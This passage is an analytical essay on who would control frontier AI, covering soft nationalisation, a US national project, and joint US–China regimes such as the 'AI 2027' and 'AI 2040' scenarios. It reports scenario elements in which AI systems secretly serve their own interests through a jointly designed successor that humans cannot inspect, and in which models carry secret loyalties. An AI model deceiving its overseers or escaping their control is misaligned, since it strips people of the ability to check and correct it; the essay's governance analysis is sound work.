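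But Cheng considers government consolidation of frontier AI development "legally, politically, and practically unlikely". The parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of their business, and a takeover would wipe out shareholder value and provoke massive resistance. The November 2027 merger in *AI 2027* is this kind of consolidation, even though the government doesn't own the result. The scenario avoids these obstacles by having the companies' leaders volunteer.

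Cheng also argues that the United States won't choose to slow frontier development without an international agreement that includes China. If he is right, the committee is more likely to vote to continue, as it does in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the committee, which includes government members, slows down without such an agreement while a Chinese company is two months behind.

A reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that if the government became very concerned about superintelligence, legal and economic obstacles would not stop it from nationalising the labs or doing something equivalent in practice. The reply was that a government can control a lab without the trouble of owning it, and that one mainly concerned with cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China can leave commercial uses to the company.

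The Oversight Committee is partial evidence for both sides. OpenBrain remains private and uses its very valuable shares to buy factories in 2028. But the president has closed its competitors, sits on its governing committee and leads the government that brokered the new structure, so a reader could fairly call this nationalisation in all but name. The main remaining difference from nationalisation is that executives also have seats on the committee. Those seats matter if the executives can outvote or block the officials, but much less if the president can threaten each executive separately.

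They also disagree about how quickly government involvement would grow. In his replies, the defender of *Soft Nationalization* expected it to grow over two to five years, to an extent that depended on how well early measures worked. OpenBrain goes from a contract with some security conditions to the merged project in about ten months. At the slower pace, the government would still be trying out reporting requirements when Agent-4 arrived.

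Companies may themselves help make the case for state involvement. In 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a lab which does this has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. The article acknowledges that this doesn't make full nationalisation imminent. A company can also accept the premise and still think it is the best judge of who should get the model.

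### Congress, courts and allies

During the 2028 campaign, voters ask the vice-president who controls the AI systems. He mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent objects to an unelected committee and wants Congress to control the AI. The vice-president replies that Congress would be much too slow, and this mostly satisfies the public.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same reply when they explain why neither Congress nor the courts stop the company earlier in 2027. It is more convincing for a decision like the October vote, when a month's delay could mean years of research, than for the questions the committee faces in the spring of 2028. The members wonder whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. They mostly put these questions off, though a legislature could have spent those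 months debating them.

Congress issues subpoenas after the leak, but its main achievement otherwise in the slowdown ending is a few payments to people who have lost their jobs. In the AI Futures Project sequel, Congress does more. It passes the testing law and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, and selected congressional committees receive the unredacted test results on Agent-4. The sequel assumes a somewhat more competent government, so it illustrates how Congress could take part but is not evidence that it would.

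LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes that Congress require the executive branch to get congressional approval before deploying certain AI systems. Such a rule would have given Congress a say when the government began to deploy Agent-5 in the race ending. It might not have covered the October vote, which was about a private company using a model internally.

The courts play an even smaller role, because the president secures the November deal by persuading the people most likely to sue, so no judge has to decide whether he can close five companies' AI projects. Foreign allies are outraged to learn that the Americans have placated them with glimpses of obsolete models, but they get no seat on the committee. In the slowdown ending, they eventually join a world government with United Nations branding that is obviously under American control.

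The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this arrangement. In its summary, it calls the outcome a "Committee Takeover" and warns that a small group in control of superintelligence could make its power permanent and ignore the law, the public and its former allies. The notes to *AI 2027* attribute the happy ending partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles". They also compare the committee to the Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a group able to shape all later generations as it pleases. Axios reported that the team's 2026 plan would instead spread power across more companies and countries.

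*AI 2027* presents the committee as unlikely to last in this form. Its members hold the real power but mostly leave democratic politics alone. The public would eventually realise this and demand control, forcing the committee to either give up its power or use the AI systems to subvert democracy.

The authors consider it plausible either that the committee would come to share control or that some of its members would seize power. If the members are divided, some could alert the press or Congress, and neither side could use the AI systems against the other. Congress might then win a share of control and perhaps pass it on to the public. But ambitious members could purge or buy off those who object, and other members might fear that a more open government would uncover past crimes. Superintelligent advice could also make seizing power unusually safe and easy. The authors expect the members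 to fight most of this out in 2028, so voters could elect a new president that November without knowing whether he would have the final say over the AI.

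## A single national project run by the state

In a national project, the government directs a single effort that combines the leading companies, their staff and their compute, and it has the final say over the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects the US government to have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, the leading labs merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies forms. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. Takeoff is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

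In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the labs merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). His precedent is the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He seems to expect that refusing would be hard.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is about what will happen, not what should happen. But he also calls the project the only sane option, and he gives mostly the same reasons for both claims. A good reason for a government to act isn't always good evidence that it will, so the two claims need to be judged separately.

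### A defence contract instead of a seizure

Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out literal nationalisation, with researchers working for the military, but he expects a subtler arrangement. He thinks the companies' relationship with the Department of Defense might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The big cloud providers, the AI labs and the government would set up a joint venture through defence contracts or something similar, which would be formally private but operate as a national security project.

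He gives few details of the mechanics, but the comparison fits two of his other views. He generally favours the private sector and is "under no illusions about the government". He also wants companies to return to selling civilian products once the dangerous period is over. He expects AI companies to follow a path similar to that of Boeing, which built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

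Aschenbrenner himself points out a limit to the comparison. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. In his project, companies would help build and run the complete system. If superintelligence is a weapon of mass destruction, private companies would have an unusually large role in developing it.

His answers to the five questions about control are uneven:

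- **Ownership:** The companies probably keep their shares in the joint venture.
- **Training and use:** The government decides. This is what makes it a national project and not just soft nationalisation.
- **The weights:** The intelligence agencies help to secure them, and the government physically protects the data centres.
- **The AI systems' orders:** They come through a "sane chain of command", which he compares to the one for nuclear weapons but doesn't design.
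- **The managers:** He suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. He doesn't say who could remove them.

The fourth answer is the least complete. Aschenbrenner says hardly anyone has worked out what the chain of command or the checks and balances should be, although he considers the project's competence perhaps the most important open question.

### Military power, spies and chief executives

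Aschenbrenner argues for a national project on military grounds. He expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons, not the internet, and can't imagine the government leaving it to a startup.

A technology's military importance doesn't usually lead to a national project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and armed forces also rely on steel, explosives and computers. Private firms supply most of these, and the government is often not even the largest customer. The government can rely on these firms because it keeps the last few steps of weapons production secret. A rival that knows how to generate electricity can't build a stealth bomber from that knowledge alone. A general AI model could be similar, if turning it into a weapon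 takes secret data, special tools and a lot of further work. The Pentagon could then protect its own applications and buy the underlying model from a company.

One reply is that AI, unlike electricity, has a single difficult step whose result a rival can steal. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but it produces a file of weights. The remaining steps may need few resources, since small teams have built useful agents on top of other companies' models. This reply seems especially strong during takeoff, because a model that can do AI research could probably do much of the work of adapting itself for military use. It shows that the government has to care about the weights, but not yet that it has to merge the companies.

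Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone requires a government project. He doubts that any private company could stop China's intelligence service from stealing model weights if that became the service's top priority. Adequate protection would mean extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure facilities and less freedom for researchers to leave. He also expects the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to help push Washington to act.

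Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, support this part of his case. They spent a year investigating for the company Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They also point out that US agencies can't legally spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies have no such constraint. An advance at a private lab might therefore help China's military before it helps America's. Much of this rests on anonymous interviews, and the published report has many redactions, so outsiders can't easily check how badly the labs are compromised.

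The main challenge comes from *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought agrees that a single project would have more money for security and fewer separate systems to defend, but argues that the government could also provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. A single project would be a more attractive target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more people and buildings to protect.

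Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. A single project would therefore do more to keep the technology from weaker thieves than from China, the thief Aschenbrenner worries about most. His argument supports close government involvement in security. In *AI 2027*, military and intelligence personnel help with security while OpenBrain's own managers still run the company.

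Aschenbrenner's next premise is that chief executives shouldn't command a force like this. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal. By the time a lab had superintelligence, it would have automated most of its staff, so an executive might be able to overthrow the government without their help. The state at least has courts, a constitution and generals who can refuse illegal orders. These checks have restrained the army for a long time, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means OpenAI, whose chief executive returned within days of the board dismissing him in November 2023.

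Automation weakens the checks on a president too. A general's refusal to follow an illegal order won't stop it if automated systems can carry it out instead. Harris and Harris favour deeper government involvement, but they warn that the constitution's safeguards weren't designed for this much power. A political appointee with a four-year term who happened to oversee the project could become more powerful than any leader in history.

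Forethought considers this the main reason not to have a single project. If several companies have similar systems, each has the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing by the others, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to one person. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else some of the benefits. A single project would face neither pressure and would work more closely with the president. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance, though it considers the question very uncertain and thinks nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

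Aschenbrenner's partial reply is that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own arsenals. This is a fair point against relying on companies to resist the state by force, but Forethought's case rests mostly on the companies' ability to inspect each other and on wider access to AI. Aschenbrenner gives good reasons to distrust an executive with a superintelligence, but his case for trusting a president with one relies mainly on the record of institutions that have never faced this situation.

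Another argument for merging the labs is safety. Aschenbrenner worries that commercial competition would push them all to rush through takeoff. A merged project could use some of its lead over China to stop and solve safety problems. Merging would also reduce the number of separate attempts to build superintelligence, each of which could produce a misaligned one.

Forethought answers that regulation could slow the companies down without merging them, and that competition can improve safety. For example, companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up when the situation changes every week. He is probably right if takeoff is as fast as in *AI 2027*, but regulation looks like a real alternative in a slower one.

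### Noticing in time

The US government might not start a project even if it had strong reasons to. Aschenbrenner expects it to act late but forcefully. One of his two examples is Covid, which few American officials took seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

The atomic bomb project took longer to start. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government formed a committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. Britain concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began in December 1941.

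The government eventually acted in both cases, so they don't show how often it fails to. With the bomb, more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full project. At its September 2027 pace, OpenBrain could make a century's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

Whether officials have time to react depends on which AI abilities arrive first. If AI can do many ordinary jobs for a few years before it can do AI research, officials would have warning from the economic shock while they could still take control of the largest computing clusters. If the same model can do both, the warning and the takeoff would come almost together. By then several companies might have enough compute and knowledge to copy the result. Officials could still seize the leading company's computers, because the evidence would be obvious, but they would have much less time to build secure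 facilities or train staff. Aschenbrenner accepts that the timing is uncertain and argues that if a project is coming anyway, it should start early.

Another difficulty is that the forecast may help bring about what it predicts. Officials who believe China threatens the nation's survival and a government project is inevitable have a reason to start one. Chinese officials who read the same forecast have a reason to respond. Both governments may then find it harder to treat AI as a shared danger that they could reduce together.

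Some evidence suggests that the essay had influence. Harris and Harris say that the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence had circulated in Silicon Valley for years and became mainstream when Aschenbrenner published. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites this as a sign that the government may seek more control. The order of events doesn't prove that the essay caused the recommendation, especially if the idea was already popular.

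A self-fulfilling forecast can still be correct. The objection is stronger against Aschenbrenner's claim that the project is inevitable. If the project depends partly on officials accepting his account of the world, a purely descriptive forecast should include the chance that they could reject it.

### Running a laboratory that people can leave

Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks it would be better than leaving startups in charge. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI lab, gives reasons to doubt even this. It works through what might happen if the government kept pushing after the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026.

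In jhallard's thought experiment, the government first forces the lab to hand over an existing model. This is of little use, because the model falls behind the best commercial systems within about three months. The government then compels the lab to train a version that won't refuse military requests. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, though they don't strike. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise.

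Investors now see a political risk and become less willing to fund the lab, which still owes huge sums for compute. The government guarantees those debts in return for seats on the board. Security clearances divide the staff, and development slows to "the speed of Lockheed Martin". The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. Aschenbrenner finds this kind of relationship between government and company reassuring, but in this scenario it is a sign of failure.

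All this rests on jhallard's claim that much of what makes a lab successful is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that nobody has written down. The state can seize chips and code without gaining a researcher's sense of which experiment to try next. It also can't force anyone to work 80 hours a week. Many of the most important researchers can easily leave because they are already rich and care more about the mission than about earning more.

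The story is deliberately simple and fits Aschenbrenner's project imperfectly. It involves one company under pressure, with rivals that can hire its staff. If all the leading American labs merged, a researcher who left would have no domestic rival to join. Some researchers could still retire, move abroad, or stay and do less. The funding problem would also be different if Congress provided trillions of dollars.

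jhallard raises a more serious counterargument too. Every leading lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks when the government squeezes it. A lab in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks much more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. A patient government could wait until the staff no longer mattered and then take control without much damage.

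This makes timing a problem for Aschenbrenner. He wants the project to start early because he thinks China will otherwise have already stolen the secrets, but the project most needs its researchers early on, and they can quit. If the government waits, it will need them less, but it may have fewer secrets left to protect. The objection about tacit knowledge has little force against the November 2027 merger in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain hardly needs its human researchers by then. The objection would have been considerably stronger in February, when the president first considered nationalising the company.

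### Racing and sabotage

Supporters of a national project usually want it to beat China. Pooling American compute could speed up research and increase the US lead, which would give the project more time to pause later, when its systems became dangerous.

Forethought doubts that this would happen. China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently. A large American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing companies. China could also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And having justified the project as a race, American leaders might find it politically impossible to stop, even with a comfortable lead. The original Manhattan Project continued even after the German bomb effort that inspired it had failed.

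Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project could not be kept secret, because its energy use would give it away. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. They think war is possible, but that each side is more likely to sabotage the other's projects to stop it from getting too far ahead. They suggest this could lead to a new and possibly unstable balance between the major AI powers. They credit the idea to correspondence with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop a framework for this kind of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM).

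If this is right, a national project might never use its lead, because its rivals would attack it before it reached superintelligence. Harris and Harris reply that sabotage is just as likely if private companies do the work. They also want the American project to delay China's progress from the start, since they don't think faster research alone would secure a large enough lead.

Their reply is only partly convincing. China would presumably fear an American superintelligence whoever owned it, but a government programme that openly aims to win is a clearer threat than several companies selling software, and it gives a rival one main target. A project that starts by disrupting Chinese research also makes retaliation more likely, a risk that Harris and Harris acknowledge and consider worth taking.

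### Two designs for a national project

The two most detailed designs differ in how much of the work the state runs. Harris and Harris argue that if one department oversees a project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, didn't think the government would run it well day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a public–private partnership in which companies would build the AI and officials would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

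Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more extreme case, in which the government centralises development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable and asks how to make it safer if it happens. One advantage she sees is that a single project could set one threshold for stopping work, without the risk that a less careful company would ignore it and get ahead.

| Feature | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse |
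|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Supervises a partnership in which companies do the work | Controls the project directly |
| Who approves a new model | Left open, with several people probably signing off on major decisions | A civilian board of technical experts, by supermajority |
| Who can halt the work | Left open, but the project must be able to stop if security, control or oversight is failing | Any technical employee for a short time, the board for longer, and the president |
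| How overseers learn of problems | They talk directly to researchers, who have a duty to report | Required reports, a channel for dissent, a special inspector general and a team that estimates risk |
| Main precedent | The nuclear chain of command | The boards that oversee American nuclear safety |

Harris and Harris keep the companies involved largely because of money. They cite an estimate that the big cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Congress could provide that much, but Harris and Harris think it would do so only after a warning so alarming that it would be too late to build a secure project. The trillions from Congress in Aschenbrenner's scenario might therefore arrive only after the project most needs them.

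Harris and Harris suggest letting investors keep profits from any models that the project can safely sell. Each company's share could depend on its market value when the labs merge. The government would pay for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund. They admit that this arrangement risks giving the companies too much influence over their regulators. It would also give investors a reason to press for the release of models that officials would rather withhold.

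Harris and Harris use the nuclear chain of command to show that not every decision has to go to the president. In some situations, the president delegates to commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, with additional checks. An AI project could similarly let operators make a few narrow decisions quickly and send the rest to someone more accountable to voters. AI is harder to govern in one respect, because a nuclear operator has very few choices and someone typing instructions to a superintelligence has almost unlimited ones. Harris and Harris suggest that once a system becomes persuasive enough, nobody on the project should be able to use it alone.

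Hastings-Woodhouse is more specific about who could block the project's decisions. Her board would have legal powers from Congress. The project would need its approval before and after a model's main training run, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. Her closest precedent for appointing the members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five experts to that board with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Unlike her proposed board, it can only make recommendations.

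The supermajority rule could make a large difference. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. With a two-thirds threshold, that vote would have failed and the project would have had to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules shift the burden of persuasion from a worried minority to the people who want to continue.

It isn't clear that a president would accept Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for long. She accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for a much more advanced model, so the rules would probably lead to pauses. If China were two months behind, a president would have a strong incentive to find a way around the board. Forethought asks more generally what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Competing companies restrain each other because they need to survive, while a board depends on a policy that the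 government can change.

Neither design fully addresses the concentration of power. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves it outside the scope of her proposal and limits her board to technical safety, so the board couldn't stop the president from using a safe model to entrench himself. Harris and Harris treat it as one of the main dangers, but mostly list the questions a designer would have to settle. They do insist that the checks be in place before the project needs them, because the people in charge might not accept new ones afterwards.

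### China centralises first

In *AI 2027*, China starts a national project in mid-2026, more than a year before Washington consolidates the American companies. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies and would prefer to invest in manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He begins to nationalise AI research by making Chinese AI companies share information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool their algorithms, data and compute.

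The Chinese government builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing and offices. The collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. The zone has 40% of the country's AI compute by February 2027 and about 70% by the end of that year. This resembles Aschenbrenner's project quite closely, including the secure site where researchers live and work.

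China acts first because it is behind. It has only about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it older chips that are harder to use, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. Spreading so little compute across several companies would make it very hard to catch up. The American president, whose country is ahead, decides against nationalisation. Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to assume that a country with a lead has more to lose from a merger than one without.

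They also assume that China's leader can order a national project without companies suing or investors demanding compensation, and that researchers will move when the state tells them to. Harris and Harris provide some support for this. They think China's government is better able than America's to concentrate hardware and industry on one project, and they cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, made some employees hand in their passports. According to other reports, local governments told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. These reports suggest that officials can keep researchers from leaving, but they don't show that rival companies would share their best ideas or that the researchers would work as well as before.

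In *AI 2027*, centralising doesn't let China catch up. China keeps falling behind in algorithms because its weaker models help less with research, so its spies steal Agent-2. The clearest benefit of centralising is security. When the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft, they do little immediate damage because the zone has no outside connections. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that a project on a secure site is easier to protect, although *AI 2027* could have described the attacks succeeding.

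The order of events also complicates Forethought's concern that one country's national project would prompt another's. In the scenario, the United States follows China in setting up a national project only in the slowdown ending, after OpenBrain has lost its lead. On this account, a president is most likely to want a national project when the American lead is small or gone, which is also when a disruptive merger would be most dangerous.

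## Control shared among countries

Countries can share control of advanced AI by owning a project together or by agreeing on limits for separate projects. In an allied consortium, friendly states jointly own or govern one project, usually to stay ahead of a rival. A single international project includes the rival as well. Under a joint regime, companies in each country keep training their own models within limits that the other governments can verify.

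In a jointly owned project, the member governments use whatever votes they have to decide what to train. Under a joint regime, the governments set a limit, and a company decides for itself what to train within it.

### Projects with several owners

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts a national project with an allied coalition around it. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. He would also offer a wider group of countries a share of the civilian benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

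The United States would still run the project. Aschenbrenner hopes the allies would act as a check on it, but he leaves open whether they would get a copy of the weights. His own precedent gives them reason to want one. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and Britain had to build its bomb alone. An ally that helps train a model but holds no copy would be in a similar position, and catching up during takeoff would be much harder than it was for Britain.

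The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a more formal version in 2025. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would certify each country's domestic AI regulation, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips, which would give countries outside the partnership a reason to cooperate. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one led by a technology company or a single state.

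In 2025, Forethought suggested another precedent, the satellite consortium Intelsat. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to build and own a global communications network. Each member's votes depended on its investment, so the United States began with about 61% of them, though it needed some foreign support for important decisions. A permanent agreement later capped any member's vote at 40%. An AI project organized this way would give the United States control at the start and its partners a growing share.

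Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes give up some control of a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because losing a vote on satellites didn't threaten anyone's survival. A government with a majority stake in superintelligence would have much more reason to keep that stake.

These designs all leave China out. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on development elsewhere and share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately don't address whether governments would agree to this.

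*5 Plan A Scenarios*, which compares alternatives to the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that putting all the work at a single shared site would make it easy to monitor but hard to govern. Member countries would have a strong incentive to smuggle out algorithmic advances. They would also argue about where to build the site, because whoever physically controls it would have a great deal of power over the others.

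| Arrangement | Kind | Who would hold the weights | Who would decide what to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition in *Situational Awareness* | Forecast, with recommendations | The American project; copies for allies left open | The US government, with allies as a check |
| Belfield's partnership | Proposal | Presumably the partnership | The United States as leader, with allies and companies |
| Forethought's Intelsat model | Proposal | Presumably the jointly owned organisation | Member states, with votes weighted by their stake |
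| MAGIC | Proposal | The consortium | Member states collectively |

### Why the diplomats in *AI 2027* agree on nothing

In the *AI 2027* scenario, diplomats in December 2027 consider merging the American and Chinese AI efforts into one megaproject and setting up an international regulator, but neither happens.

One obstacle to shared control is that each side would have to trust the other. In AI 2027, officials ask in the summer of 2027 how anyone could monitor and enforce an AI arms control agreement, and they have no good answer. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the equipment for checking what a data centre is doing would take one to two years to get ready. If governments started in December 2027, they would have it in late 2028 at the earliest, after superintelligence has arrived in both of the scenario's endings.

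The two sides would also struggle to agree on shares of control, because the United States has far more compute. If votes in a merged project were equal, the United States would lose most of that advantage, while votes in proportion to compute would make China's weakness permanent. In the race ending, the president sees no reason to stop while he is winning.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems eventually negotiate a settlement between the two countries and announce that they will jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the peace. Both governments welcome this, and neither can tell that the new system serves the AIs that built it. In this story, a treaty that humans can't check is therefore of little use. In the team's next scenario, the countries make the deal while humans can still check it.

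### How the joint regime in *AI 2040* works

Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments make their deal before either has superintelligence. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the plan's leading principle is "buy time". He wants AI research to progress every year at something like a normal pace instead of going through a takeoff.

The American president proposes the regime in the late 2020s, after several alarming AI releases convince officials that they have lost control of events. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Because neither side trusts the other, the agreement has to be worth signing even for a government that expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

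As Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, verification starts with chips because they are hard to make and hard to hide. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can produce them. The two governments order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they comply. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors trace the rest through sales records. Each side could find an estimated 98.5% of the other's chips this way.

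The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing, and auditors check that nobody has tampered with it.

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models in these data centres, but they may not train models above a shared capability ceiling, which the United States and China raise together. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies must also publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers stay private. One aim is to let several companies in several countries reach a similar level of capability.

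In the mid-2030s the governments keep AI capability capped at about the level of the best human experts. The authors think people can still contain AI systems at that level, even though the systems may not share their goals. Millions or billions of these systems then work on alignment until about 2040. The regime also covers economic growth. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be nine times larger after a decade, and America could then crush China. The two governments therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor.

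The proposal is for the governments to stop only temporarily, because the deal is expected to fail eventually. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous model on a university department's computers, inspectors can't be sure of finding every project.

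### The five questions under Plan A

Private owners keep the companies and presumably most of the compute, although governments control where the chips go. The reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement who had expected a government takeover in the scenario doubts that private ownership is compatible with a deal with China. Only a government that believed in superintelligence would sign, the reader argues, and it would hardly leave superintelligence to companies. But a government that worried mainly about losing control of AI could sign and leave the companies private, because it would need limits more than ownership. The tension is real, though, because the beliefs that make officials willing to sign are close to the ones that make them want to take over.

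Under Plan A, the company decides whether to train a model below the ceiling, and the two governments decide above it. Plan A is therefore a joint regime rather than company control, even though companies do all the work.

Guards and inspectors protect the weights. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices as they leave. AI systems from other companies and countries also monitor each system. This makes it harder for a company's managers, or for its own government, to use a model without the other side noticing.

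Plan A leaves partly open whose orders the systems follow. People spend much of the 2030s debating how far the systems should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. Alexander expects each country either to give its systems that country's values or to let companies and individuals choose. Publishing the training methods should at least make it harder to build a secret loyalty into a model.

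Boards and shareholders can presumably still replace a company's managers. But around 2040, governments give the final say over the most dangerous powers to AI systems they have come to trust. Presidents and party leaders keep making policy, but an AI system would refuse if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch.

Other countries have little influence over any of this. They agree to follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says their participation isn't strictly necessary. They are better off than America's allies in *AI 2027*, who see only obsolete models, but they depend on two governments continuing to find it convenient to share.

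### A secret project on the missing chips

If each side can find 98.5% of the other's chips, either could still hide 1.5% of its own. The authors estimate that a secret project using those hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. The whole schedule depends on this estimate, because the two governments plan to finish their alignment work before such a project could overtake them.

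One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement took the scenario to imply that a covert Chinese project would succeed in about 2044, and asked why it would need so long when the companies had been only about a year from superintelligence at the time of the deal. The team answered that the covert project would have much less compute. At the start of 2029, the world in the scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and about half of them are used for AI research. The covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000. This fits the figure of 1.5% if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips and hides 1.5% of its share.

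The covert project therefore has about 1/200 of the compute that the companies had been using for research. Compute limits how many experiments a project can run, how large a model it can train and how many AI researchers it can run at once. If research speed were proportional to compute, one year of the companies' work would take the covert project about 200 years. The paper's estimate is much shorter, presumably because 200 times more compute doesn't make research 200 times faster and because the covert project can read everything that the legal companies publish.

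Publication is an obvious weakness, because anyone who cheats can use the published research. The proposal is meant to limit this problem by making legal progress come mostly from larger computers and only a little from better algorithms. A secret project can copy a published algorithm in days, but it still needs its own data centre. Companies also have less reason to invest in algorithms if they must publish the results.

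How well this would work is uncertain. On a podcast, Romeo Dean, a co-author, accepted an objection that publishing can attract researchers as well as discourage investment. He concluded that the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come mostly from regulation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement described a hypothetical case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and some academics suspect that it has made the company's model smarter. By the time the understaffed American regulator has raised the matter with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic crisis. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two through regulation.

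This seems a serious problem, because several such episodes could add up to a large gain for a secret project. Inspectors can check the physical parts of Plan A by counting objects, but this part depends on officials recognising a dangerous idea before it spreads.

A single breakthrough could be worse. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether the team's model allows for a covert project that develops an AI design closer to the human brain. The reply was that sudden improvements that need far less compute than the leading models have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That is reasonable given past experience, but the scenario's 2030s contain millions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts, and the plan depends on governments keeping them away from this kind of research. One rule in *AI 2040* is that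 publicly available models should be bad at such research.

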